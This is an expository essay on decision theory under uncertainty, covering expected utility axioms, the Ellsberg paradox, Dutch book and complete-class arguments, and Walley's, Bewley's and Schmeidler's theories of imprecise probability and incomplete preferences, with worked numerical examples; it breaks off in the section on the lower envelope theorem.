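# Imprecise probabilities, non-additive expected utility and Knightian decision theory: decisions with incomplete preferences

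## Expected utility and the assumptions its rivals drop

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In its standard form, expected utility theory, one probability function represents the agent's beliefs, one utility function represents its desires, and the agent ranks its options by their probability-weighted average utility. Peter Walley, Truman Bewley and David Schmeidler each built an alternative in the 1980s and early 1990s. Walley, a statistician, replaced the single probability with separate buying and selling prices for bets, in what statisticians now call the theory of imprecise probabilities. Bewley, an economist, named his theory after Frank Knight, who in 1921 had distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Schmeidler, also an economist, did not require the probabilities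 of two mutually exclusive events to add up to the probability that one or the other happens.

Walley's and Bewley's theories allow an agent to find two options incomparable, but Schmeidler's does not. Whether each theory gives a coherent account of choice when preferences are incomplete depends largely on which parts of expected utility theory it drops.

### States, acts and utilities

A state is a way the world might be, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the terms with a cook who may crack one more egg into an omelet. The egg is either fresh or rotten. Adding it yields a large omelet in the first state and a ruined one in the second, while leaving it out yields a small omelet in both. Suppose the cook's utilities are 10 for the large omelet, 6 for the small one and 0 for the ruined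 one, and that the cook gives probability 0.9 to the egg's being fresh. The expected utility of an act *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over the states *s*.

Adding the egg has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and leaving it out has an expected utility of 6, so the cook should add it. If the probability of a fresh egg were below 0.6, the cook should leave it out. A gamble is an act whose outcomes are in units of utility, so the cook is in effect choosing between the gambles (10, 0) and (6, 6).

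Nobody observes these probabilities and utilities directly, so most decision theorists start from preferences between acts. They then prove a representation theorem: if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, some probability and utility functions exist such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first such axioms in 1944, for lotteries with given probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. Bewley and many later economists started from a third version, which Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963.

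### The Anscombe-Aumann setting

Anscombe and Aumann's setting combines two kinds of uncertainty. People may reasonably disagree about which horse will win a race, but everyone accepts the same odds for a roulette wheel. An act in this setting assigns to each horse a roulette lottery over prizes, which is played after the race. For example, the agent might get a prize with chance 1/2 if the first horse wins and with chance 1/3 if the second wins.

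The gain from this arrangement is that any two acts can be mixed. The mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*h* is the act that gives, in every state, the lottery of *f* with chance α and the lottery of *h* with chance 1 − α. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) set out five axioms on preferences between such acts:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two acts.
- Transitivity: if *f* is at least as good as *g*, and *g* as *h*, then *f* is at least as good as *h*.
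- Independence: mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Continuity (the "Archimedean" axiom): if *f* is better than *g* and *g* better than *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture is worse. No act is infinitely good or bad compared with another.
- State independence: the agent ranks two roulette lotteries the same way whichever horse has won, leaving aside states that never affect its preferences.

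Preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are a probability μ over states and a utility *u* over prizes such that the agent ranks acts by

U(*f*) = Σ μ(*s*) · [expected *u* of the lottery *f*(*s*)].

If the agent strictly prefers some act to another, μ is unique, and *u* is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. We can use the wheel to measure belief. A cook who is indifferent between winning a prize if the egg is fresh and winning it with probability 0.9 on the wheel has μ(fresh) = 0.9.

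The probabilities cannot be recovered without state independence, because the other four axioms yield only a separate utility function for each state. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, adds that even with the full set of axioms, the probabilities are partly a matter of convention. Someone who gives each of two states probability 1/2, but for whom every prize matters nine times as much in the first, makes exactly the same choices as someone with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and constant utilities. The theorem gives a unique probability only if the scale of utility is assumed to be the same in every state.

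### Completeness and incomparability

Write *f* ≿ *g* for "the agent finds *f* at least as good as *g*". Completeness is then the axiom that, for all acts *f* and *g*,

*f* ≿ *g* or *g* ≿ *f*.

If only the first holds, the agent strictly prefers *f* (written *f* ≻ *g*). If both hold, it is indifferent. The axiom excludes incomparability, the case where neither holds.

Doubts about completeness are nearly as old as expected utility theory. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, count von Neumann, Morgenstern and Anscombe among those who thought it unrealistic to assume that an agent can always compare two options. Aumann went further in 1962, when he called all the axioms doubtful as descriptions of real people but singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces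 without the completeness axiom*, 2021). On this view, an agent with incomplete preferences need not be making a mistake.

Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. For example, an investor may have no preference between 40 dollars in cash and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a new drug passes its trial. If the investor is indifferent and the cash is raised to 41 dollars, they must now prefer the cash, because 41 dollars is better than something exactly as good as the ticket. If they instead have too little idea of the drug's chances to compare the two, they may still have no preference, and the ticket is then incomparable with both sums.

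Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, makes a sceptical remark about whether behaviour can reveal the difference between incomparability and indifference. Someone who picks *x* over *y* either will or will not take a small bribe to switch, so anyone who reads every choice as a preference will find no room for incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) takes the opposite side and treats insensitivity to small improvements as the behavioural difference that sceptics deny. A single choice cannot settle the dispute, but a pattern of choices can provide some evidence. Suppose the investor refuses to exchange the ticket for either 40 or 41 dollars, and also refuses to exchange either sum for the ticket. Read as complete preferences, these refusals make the ticket exactly as good as 40 dollars and exactly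 as good as 41, which contradicts transitivity given that more money is better. One can then drop completeness, or keep it and say that indifference is intransitive. Bewley thinks that what the literature calls intransitive indifference is often incompleteness. He holds that preference explains only some choices, and that choices between incomparable options may be erratic without being irrational.

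### Independence

The exact form of the independence axiom is that, for all acts *f*, *g* and *h* and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

*f* ≿ *g* if and only if α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≿ α*g* + (1 − α)*h*.

The argument for independence is that the agent receives *h* with chance 1 − α whatever it chooses, so only the remaining chance α, where it faces *f* or *g*, should affect the choice. Savage's counterpart, the sure-thing principle, uses events instead of roulette odds. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent's preference between them should not depend on those shared outcomes.

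The case against independence is that mixing gambles can hedge against uncertainty. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) consider two states about which the agent knows nothing, and the gambles *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (0, 1). By symmetry, the agent might call them equally good. Now mix each half and half with *f*. The first mixture is still *f*, but the second is (½, ½), which pays the same in either state. An agent who dislikes not knowing the odds has a reason to prefer the second mixture, though independence requires indifference. The act mixed into both gambles, here *f*, is therefore relevant to the choice, because it cancels the uncertainty in *g* but not in *f* itself.

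### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, turned this dislike of unknown odds into a direct test of Savage's theory. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion (Ellsberg's own colours were red, black and yellow). Someone draws one ball at random, and each of four bets pays 100 dollars on some colours and nothing on the rest. With the utility of the prize set at 1 and of nothing at 0, the bets are:

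| Bet | Red (30) | Blue | Yellow | Wins on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | red |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | blue |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | red or yellow |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | blue or yellow |

Ellsberg reported that people very often preferred I to II and also IV to III. Both favoured bets have known odds, 1/3 and 2/3. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be any probabilities for the three colours:

I over II requires *r* > *b*.
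IV over III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and hence *b* > *r*.

No numbers satisfy both lines. A different utility for money would not help, since each bet has the same two possible payoffs. Looking only at the worst payoff cannot explain the choices either, because that payoff is zero in all four bets. Ellsberg proposed that people respond both to how likely they judge each event and to the ambiguity of their information, meaning how scanty, unreliable or conflicting it is. His evidence at this stage was informal questioning, and controlled experiments came later. Still, some of those he questioned, including Savage, were committed to the axioms and yet kept their answers after thinking them over.

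These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because I differs from III, and II from IV, only in the payoff on yellow, which is the same for I and II and the same for III and IV. They also violate independence in the Anscombe-Aumann setting. Mixing I and II each half and half with a bet on yellow, (0, 0, 1), gives (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Mixing III and IV each half and half with the gamble that pays nothing gives the same two gambles. By independence, anyone who strictly prefers I to II must therefore strictly prefer III to IV. This argument does not use completeness, so a theorist who drops completeness but keeps independence still cannot count both of the common choices as strict preferences.

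### Credal sets

What the urn does tell the agent is that red has probability 1/3 and that blue has some probability between 0 and 2/3. Ellsberg described the agent's information by all the "reasonable" distributions together:

{ (1/3, *b*, 2/3 − *b*) : 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 2/3 }.

A credal set is the set of probability functions that represents an agent's belief. Economists call it a set of priors. One common picture is a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion, and the agent believes whatever the committee as a whole supports. In the standard theory, the agent's set contains a single function.

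A credal set carries more information than a list of probability ranges. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every function in the set makes them sum to exactly 2/3, which cannot be inferred from those ranges alone. The set also does not merely describe an agent who has one true probability function but cannot identify it. If it did, some function in the set would fit the agent's preferences, and the two lines above show that no function fits the common preferences.

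### What each theory gives up

| | Completeness | Independence | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walley | dropped | kept | buying and selling prices, equivalent to a credal set |
| Bewley | dropped | kept | credal set |
| Schmeidler | kept | weakened | one non-additive probability |

Bewley keeps the standard Anscombe-Aumann axioms except completeness (Hill 2016). The agent then prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the credal set. In Ellsberg's urn, bet I is worth 1/3 and bet II anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so neither is preferred. The same is true of bets III and IV. The common choices are consistent with the theory, but preference alone does not explain them, and Bewley needs a further assumption to predict what the agent will do.

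Walley began with the bets an agent is willing to accept and had no axiom called independence. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that a theory of acceptable bets like his is nonetheless equivalent to a theory of incomplete preferences with independence, provided there is a worst outcome and bets may pay in several kinds of prize. Under independence, whether an agent prefers *f* to *g* depends only on the difference *f* − *g*, and preferring *f* to *g* amounts to being willing to accept that difference as a bet.

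Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, requires the agent to rank all acts but applies independence only to comonotonic acts, whose payoffs never order two states in opposite ways. The bets on red and yellow are not comonotonic, because one pays more on red and the other pays more on yellow. The mixing argument against Ellsberg's common choices therefore fails, and Schmeidler can treat both choices as strict preferences.

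All three theories replace the single probability but largely keep the single utility function. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that Walley's theory uses a linear, precisely specified utility scale. Bewley assumes complete preferences once the state is known, and Schmeidler's agent has complete preferences throughout. But a patient who knows exactly what two treatments will do may still be unable to rank them, if one adds years of life and the other preserves the ability to walk. No set of probabilities can represent this kind of incompleteness. Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call it indecisiveness in tastes, as opposed to indecisiveness in beliefs. Representing it requires a set of utility functions. When both beliefs and tastes are unsettled, Nau distinguishes two models. In one, any probability in a set can be paired with any utility in another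 set. In the other, the pairs are fixed, as on a committee where each member has their own probabilities and utilities.

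## The case for one probability and one utility function

Anyone who gives up completeness or independence has to answer the arguments for keeping them. The best-known argument for precise probabilities concerns betting. Frank Ramsey sketched it in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on it in *La prévision* (1937).

### De Finetti's betting argument

De Finetti's agent must name a price μ for every gamble *X*. An opponent then picks a number *c*, and the agent receives *c*(*X* − μ). If *c* is positive, the agent buys *c* units of the gamble at μ each, and if *c* is negative, it sells |*c*| units at the same price. The opponent may combine any finite number of these transactions. The agent's degree of belief in an event is its price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

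Suppose one ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 if it does not. An agent prices each at 0.51, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. An opponent sells the agent both tickets for 1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 0.02. Prices that are too low also lead to a certain loss. If the agent prices the tickets at 0.40 and 0.50, the opponent buys both for 0.90, and the agent must pay out 1, losing 0.10. Only prices that add up to exactly 1 avoid a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

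In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek sketches how the other laws of probability follow. An agent with a negative price for a ticket would pay someone to take it, and an agent that prices an event that is sure to happen below 1 would sell a ticket for less than it must pay out. Conversely, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that an agent whose prices are probabilities cannot be made to lose for certain. Each transaction *c*(*X* − μ) has an expected value of zero under those probabilities, so any sum of transactions does too, but a sum that was negative in every state would have a negative expected value. Hájek insists on this converse because a sure loss would be no reason to obey the laws of probability if agents who obeyed them faced one too.

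One objection is that the agent can refuse to bet, but Ramsey's reading of the argument survives this. The agent with two prices of 0.51 values a certain payment of 1 at 1.02 when it comes as a pair of tickets, which is inconsistent whether or not a bookmaker exploits it. Another objection is that two bets together may be worth more or less than the sum of their values. In Hájek's example, neither prize alone would pay for a bus ticket home, but the two together would. Measuring the prizes in utility helps, but theorists usually define utility through a representation theorem. Hájek notes that such a theorem already yields probabilities, so the betting argument adds little. The usual representation theorems also assume completeness.

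The premise that matters most for incomplete preferences is that the agent names a single price at which it will both buy and sell. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* identifies this as the requirement that later theories relax. In the rain example, the agent's prices must not add up to more than 1 because it buys at those prices, and must not add up to less than 1 because it also sells at them. An agent could instead offer to buy either ticket for at most 0.30 and sell either for at least 0.70. If it buys both, it pays at most 0.60 and is certain to receive 1. If it sells both, it collects at least 1.40 and pays out 1. No combination of bets makes it lose for certain, even though its buying prices add up to less than 1.

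This caution can still make the agent miss a sure profit. If someone offers it the rain ticket for 0.45 and later the other ticket for 0.45, it may refuse both, although the pair costs 0.90 and is certain to pay 1. An orthodox critic can count the missed 0.10 as a loss. But the agent would buy both tickets if it knew that both offers were coming, and without knowing this it could not have recognized the bargain.

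### What a forced choice reveals

A more direct argument for completeness is that an agent facing two options has to take one of them, even if that means doing nothing. If the agent always finds the option it takes at least as good as the one it rejects, its choices rank every pair of options it could face.

Bewley replies by separating two senses of "rational". In the first, rational people use reason and the information they have to further their own interests and values as best they can. They act on the preferences they have, but need not have a preference about everything. In the second, all behaviour maximises some preference. The argument from forced choice depends on this much stronger claim, which Bewley thinks is probably false unless one defines preference as choice. By that definition, even people acting under threat of violence do what they want. A theorist can make the claim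 testable by requiring choices to be transitive, but Bewley thinks everyday life contains too many inconsistent choices and unresolved conflicts for such a model to be accurate.

The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities, has two further objections to reading preferences off behaviour alone. The first is that behaviour only sometimes reveals what a person wants, and nobody can tell when it does without knowing more about the person's state of mind. Someone who ticks the first of two pension funds on a form may prefer that fund, or may just want to hand in the form. The second is that we explain choices by the preferences behind them, which we could not do if preferring a fund just meant ticking its box.

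A defender of completeness can fall back on calling it an ideal. Real people may fail to rank some options because they lack the time or self-knowledge, much as they fail to notice all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Mark Kaplan answered in 1983 that this is the wrong ideal. An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness and the other standard axioms has an exact probability for every hypothesis, and Kaplan thinks that an agent with thin evidence should not have one. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning but very little evidence would still settle on an exact probability, as the orthodox view holds. I know of no fact about what people choose that could decide this, so the orthodox side needs to show that leaving options unranked does some harm.

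### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's theorem shows such a harm without relying on a bookmaker. Wald compared decision rules, which fix in advance what to do after each possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it.

Suppose the cook with the doubtful egg can smell it first. A fresh egg smells fine 90% of the time, and a rotten egg smells bad 80% of the time. With the earlier utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the four possible rules have these expected utilities in each state:

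| Rule | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Always add it | 10 | 0 |
| Never add it | 6 | 6 |
| Add it if it smells fine | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Add it if it smells bad | 6.4 | 1.2 |

Adding the egg only if it smells bad is dominated, because adding it only if it smells fine is better in both states. The other three rules are admissible, and each is optimal for some prior (the probability the cook gives to "fresh" before smelling the egg). Never adding the egg is best for priors up to 0.25, always adding it is best from about 0.92 upwards, and adding it only if it smells fine is best in between.

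Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that this holds quite generally. For any rule that is optimal for no prior, some rule that is optimal for a prior does at least as well in every state. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give a geometric proof for finitely many states. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the different states. The agent may also pick between rules at random, which fills in the space between the points and makes the set convex. Nothing in the set improves on an admissible point in every coordinate, so a flat surface (with two states, a straight line) can touch the set at that point with the whole set on one side. The equation of the surface gives each state a nonnegative weight. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior for which the rule is optimal.

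The proof assumes that expected losses are finite and that the set of attainable points includes its relevant edge. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, note that in infinite problems, some admissible rules may not be optimal for any ordinary prior unless strong compactness and continuity assumptions hold. They restore the link between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing priors that give some states infinitely small probabilities.

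The theorem requires only that the agent avoid a policy when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. But it takes the loss function (or here the utilities) as given. Polson and Zantedeschi stress that a rule is dominated only relative to the losses the analyst has declared, and *There are no coherence theorems* makes the related objection that the theorem assumes complete preferences. A patient who cannot rank extra years of life against the ability to walk has no single number to enter in each column of the table, and the theorem cannot show that the patient ought to have one.

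Walley's and Bewley's agents do have such numbers, so the theorem applies to them, but it does not show that they have a prior. A cook who trusts the smell makes the choice that is optimal under every prior from 0.25 to about 0.92. A cook whose credal set runs from 0.10 to 0.95 could pick any of the three admissible rules, and an observer could always find a prior to match. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Winning isn't enough*, conclude that dominance arguments show only that one can model an agent as if it had a prior, and that this prior may have nothing to do with the beliefs the agent endorses. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, similarly grant that in betting a prior can rationalise an agent's coherent beliefs although the agent "may not truly have one".

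The theorem has more force when it covers several decisions at once. Suppose the cook makes two omelets with eggs from one carton, which are either both fresh or both rotten, and the utilities of the omelets add up. Never adding the first egg and always adding the second yields 16 if the eggs are fresh and 6 if they are rotten. Trusting the smell both times yields 19.2 and 9.6. Each half of the first plan is admissible on its own, but the plan is dominated because its halves are optimal under different priors. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore end up with a dominated plan if it picks freely among admissible options at each step. It can avoid this by choosing an admissible plan for both omelets and keeping to it, and the debate over money pumps is largely about whether it has reason to do so.

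### The sure-thing argument

Independence has its own defence, which starts from reasoning by cases. Suppose someone will first announce whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it is yellow, both bets in each pair pay the same. If it is not, the choice between I and II is the same as the choice between III and IV, since in each pair one bet wins on red and the other on blue. So anyone who prefers red in one pair should apparently prefer it in the other.

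Howard Raiffa sharpened the point in a reply to Ellsberg in 1961. Offer people with the common preferences, for I over II and IV over III, a coin toss that gives them I on heads and IV on tails, or a toss that gives them II on heads and III on tails. They should want the first toss, because they prefer what it gives them however the coin lands. But the two tosses offer the same chances:

| Coin toss | Red | Blue | Yellow |
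|---|---|---|---|
| I on heads, IV on tails | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| II on heads, III on tails | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Whatever colour comes up, either toss wins with chance ½. A strict preference between them would be a preference between identical prospects.

The reply is again that a mixture can hedge against unknown odds. Bet II wins with a chance between 0 and 2/3, and III with a chance between 1/3 and 1. Each additional blue ball raises the chance of winning II and lowers that of III by the same amount, so a fair coin toss between them wins with a chance of exactly 1/2. Bets I and IV already have known odds, so mixing them has no uncertainty about the odds to remove. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can therefore prefer I to II and IV to III and still be indifferent between the two tosses. The payoff on yellow matters for the same reason. Adding it to the bet on blue makes the unknown chance of winning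 exactly 2/3, but adding it to the bet on red makes the known chance unknown.

A defender of independence can answer that only one ball will be drawn from the urn, so nobody collects the payoffs on both yellow and blue. A left boot, by contrast, makes a right boot more valuable because one can wear both. This is a good reason to deny that the prizes affect each other's value. But it does not settle whether an agent may care about the odds of the whole bet before the draw, and the dispute over independence depends on the answer to that question.

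Bewley's reason for keeping independence is that when the probabilities are known and a gamble is repeated many times, average winnings come close to the expected value, and it would be foolish to ignore that. That argument does not extend to a single draw from an urn of unknown composition. Schmeidler can accept the argument in full, because his weaker axiom still requires independence among lotteries with known odds.

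### The premises the rivals reject

De Finetti's single price follows from completeness and independence. Suppose an agent will not buy the gamble *X* at the price μ, because it does not find *X* − μ at least as good as not betting. By completeness, it strictly prefers not betting to *X* − μ. Mix each option half and half with μ − *X*, the result of selling *X* at that price. The mixture with not betting is ½(μ − *X*), and the mixture with *X* − μ is zero in every state. By independence, the agent prefers ½(μ − *X*) to zero and, by independence again, μ − *X* to zero. It will therefore sell *X* at any price at which it refuses to buy it.

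Walley and Bewley reject the step that uses completeness. Their agents can decline to buy or sell at 0.50 without preferring no bet to either trade. Schmeidler rejects the mixing step. His agent ranks all options but may strictly prefer no bet to either buying or selling at 0.50, because each trade alone exposes it to unknown odds, and making both would cancel that exposure.

If rationality requires both completeness and independence, then, given the more technical axioms, it also requires a single probability function and a single utility function. But the need to avoid sure losses and dominated rules does not establish either completeness or independence. Avoiding them requires only that an agent's bets and plans fit some probability function, and an agent with a set of probability functions can meet that condition. These arguments give even less support to a single utility function, because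 de Finetti and Wald both assume payoffs already measured on one scale.

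## Walley: lower previsions and one-sided betting

In 1961 Cedric Smith questioned de Finetti's assumption that an agent who refuses to buy a bet at a given price must sell it at that price, and Peter Walley later built his theory on this idea (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Smith, a statistician who sympathised with Savage, agreed that betting odds reveal the strength of a person's beliefs, but he argued that the odds people will accept fix their probabilities only within intervals.

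Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, quotes Smith's illustration. Someone will stake 2 units to win 1 if the sun shines, and 1 unit to win 4 if it rains. This person will therefore pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the sun shines, and up to 1/5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If one of the two must happen, buying the rain ticket at 1/5 is equivalent to selling the sun ticket at 4/5. The person therefore regards sun as between two and four times as probable as rain, and Smith saw no need to be more precise.

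Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, still described this as a relaxation of Savage's assumptions that did not greatly affect the results. In 1975 Peter Williams extended the idea to gambles with any payoffs and to conditional bets, in a technical report that, according to Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, was not published until 2007. Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed it into a general theory of statistics. This later theory departs further from Savage, since an agent may have no best option and its probabilities for events do not determine what it would pay for other gambles.

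### Buying and selling prices

The lower prevision of a gamble *f*, written *L*(*f*), is the supremum of the prices at which the agent commits to buy it. The agent commits to buying at every price below *L*(*f*), but the theory does not specify what it does at *L*(*f*) itself. The upper prevision *U*(*f*) is the infimum of the prices at which the agent commits to sell. The agent commits to selling at every price above *U*(*f*), and its behavior at *U*(*f*) is again unspecified. Prices and payoffs are in units of utility, though money can be used if the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth.

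Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives the example of a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball pays 10,000 euros, a red one 5,000 and a black one nothing. Suppose he knows only that there are no black balls. He can safely pay up to 5,000 for the draw, because he will get at least that much back. He can also safely sell his prize unseen for anything above 10,000. At any price in between, he could gain or lose depending on the colour drawn, and he doesn't know the mix of green and red. A cautious contestant therefore sets *L* at 5,000 and *U* at 10,000. If he instead knew that the urn held five green balls, four red and one black, both prices would be 7,000, the expected value. De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the two prices coincide for every gamble.

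The two prices are linked. An agent that sells *f* for μ ends up with μ − *f*, which is also what it would have after buying −*f* for −μ. Therefore

*U*(*f*) = −*L*(−*f*),

and a theorist needs to study only one of the two functions. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the prices are the event's lower and upper probability. Selling a ticket on rain for 0.6 has the same result as buying a ticket on no rain for 0.4, so the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

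The agent is not obliged to trade at a price between its buying and selling prices, but Wheeler points out that it is not obliged to abstain either. Each of its two prices is based on comparing a single trade with doing nothing, so if the agent has other alternatives, the prices for that trade alone do not determine its choice.

### Sure loss and incoherence

Consider an agent that sets buying prices for three tickets on a football match: 0.3 for a win by the home team, 0.2 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss. Buying all three costs 0.7 and returns 1, so this combination makes a profit. In general, an agent's prices avoid sure loss if no combination of purchases at those prices loses in every state. For any priced gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ and any quantities λ₁, …, λₙ that are not negative, this requires

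max over *s* of Σ λᵢ [*f*ᵢ(*s*) − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

With infinitely many states, a supremum replaces the maximum. Miranda (2012), in *Coherent lower previsions*, gives an example of an agent who fails this test when pricing tickets on the winner of a tennis tournament. The agent's prices are 0.45 for Federer, 0.20 for Nadal, 0.35 for Djokovic and 0.05 for anyone else, which add up to 1.05. Even if the agent pays 0.01 less for each ticket, the full set costs 1.01 and is certain to return exactly 1.

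Coherence is a stronger requirement. It adds that no buying price may be lower than the agent's other prices already imply. For any priced gamble *f*₀ and any λ₀ ≥ 0, it requires

max over *s* of { Σ λᵢ [*f*ᵢ(*s*) − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] − λ₀ [*f*₀(*s*) − *L*(*f*₀)] } ≥ 0.

When λ₀ = 0, this condition reduces to avoiding sure loss. If it fails only for some positive λ₀, the agent already accepts a bundle of bets that is worse in every state than buying λ₀ units of *f*₀ at slightly more than *L*(*f*₀), so it should be willing to pay more for *f*₀ than it has said.

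Suppose the agent in the football example adds that it will not sell the loss ticket for less than 0.6, so its upper probability for a loss is 0.6. It has already agreed to buy the win ticket for 0.3 and the draw ticket for 0.2. Together these cost 0.5 and pay 1 if the team wins or draws, so the agent gains 0.5 in either case and forfeits 0.5 if the team loses. Selling the loss ticket for 0.5 has the same result. The stated 0.6 is therefore incoherent, and the agent's upper probability for a loss should be at most 0.5.

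Nobody can use this mistake to make the agent lose for certain. De Cooman's *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models and their behavioural interpretation* describes the mistake as not being fully aware of what one's own betting rates imply. Coherence is thus a demand on the agent's reasoning, and a critic who accepts only arguments from certain loss could reject it.

When the agent has a price for every gamble, coherence is equivalent to three conditions:

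- *L*(*f*) ≥ min *f*: the agent will pay at least the worst payoff.
- *L*(λ*f*) = λ*L*(*f*) for every λ > 0: doubling the stakes doubles the price.
- *L*(*f* + *g*) ≥ *L*(*f*) + *L*(*g*): the agent will pay at least as much for two gambles together as for each separately.

De Finetti requires equality in the last condition, which makes *L* an ordinary expectation. Walley allows an inequality because two gambles may offset each other's uncertainty. In the football example, the agent will pay 0.3 for a ticket on a win and 0.4 for a ticket on anything else, but 1 for the pair, which is certain to return 1.

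Coherence does not require an agent to make good use of its evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 10,000 tosses could still refuse to pay anything for a ticket on heads. Their prices would be coherent as long as they were equally cautious about everything else. Miranda separates this internal consistency from whether the prices fit the evidence, and notes that Walley thought one could argue for further principles.

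### Natural extension

The three ticket prices also have consequences for gambles the agent has not yet considered. Suppose someone offers it a gamble *f* that pays 10 if the home team wins, 4 if it draws and −5 if it loses. The agent can reproduce this gamble with 15 win tickets and 9 draw tickets, which it is already committed to buying:

| Transaction | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 15 win tickets at 0.3 | 10.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
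| Buy 9 draw tickets at 0.2 | −1.8 | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| Both together | 8.7 | 2.7 | −6.3 |
| Buy *f* at 1.3 | 8.7 | 2.7 | −6.3 |

The last two rows are identical, so the agent should be willing to pay 1.3 for *f*. No other combination of its commitments supports a higher price. The general rule is

*E*(*f*) = the supremum of all μ such that *f* − μ ≥ Σ λᵢ [*f*ᵢ − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] in every state,

for some priced gambles *f*ᵢ and quantities λᵢ ≥ 0. Walley calls *E* the natural extension of the stated prices. If those prices avoid sure loss, *E* gives the lowest coherent prices for all gambles that are at least as high as the stated ones. With finitely many states and stated prices, a computer can find *E*(*f*) by linear programming.

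The selling price follows from the rule for −*f*. Buying 6 draw tickets and 15 loss tickets at 0.2 each costs 4.2 and gives net payoffs of −4.2, 1.8 and 10.8 in the three states, the same as selling *f* for 5.8. The agent's implied buying and selling prices for *f* are therefore 1.3 and 5.8.

Suppose the agent instead announces a buying price of 1 for *f*. This price avoids sure loss because it is lower than what the agent could already justify paying. But it is incoherent, because the ticket purchases in the table leave the agent 0.3 worse off in every state than buying *f* for 1. Natural extension raises the price to 1.3.

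The agent may also commit to more than its ticket prices imply. A buying price of 2 for *f* is coherent and adds a new opinion about the match. A price of 5 also avoids sure loss, but it implies a price of about 0.47 for the win ticket, so the stated 0.3 is too low. At a price of 6, an agent that buys *f* along with 6 draw tickets and 15 loss tickets loses 0.2 whatever happens.

De Cooman compares this procedure to logical deduction. Prices that avoid sure loss correspond to a consistent set of statements, coherent prices correspond to a set that contains all its own consequences, and natural extension corresponds to deducing those consequences. If the original prices lead to sure loss, the formula gives an infinite buying price for every gamble, much as a contradiction implies every statement. A precise probability corresponds to a theory that settles every question, so insisting on one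 is like insisting that a person with consistent beliefs must have an opinion about everything.

Natural extension adds no preferences beyond those the agent's commitments imply. Smith did add some in his 1977 paper, when he discussed how satisfied a statistician would be with various conclusions. He first allowed some of these outcomes to be incomparable, then filled in the missing comparisons, requiring only that the ordering stay transitive. This is always possible when there are finitely many outcomes, but nothing in the original judgements supports one way of completing the ordering over another.

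### The lower envelope theorem

The prices 1.3 and 5.8 can also be found from a credal set. The probability functions compatible with the three ticket prices give a win at least 0.3 and a draw and a loss at least 0.2 each. They form a triangle with these corners:

| Win | Draw | Loss | Expected value of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
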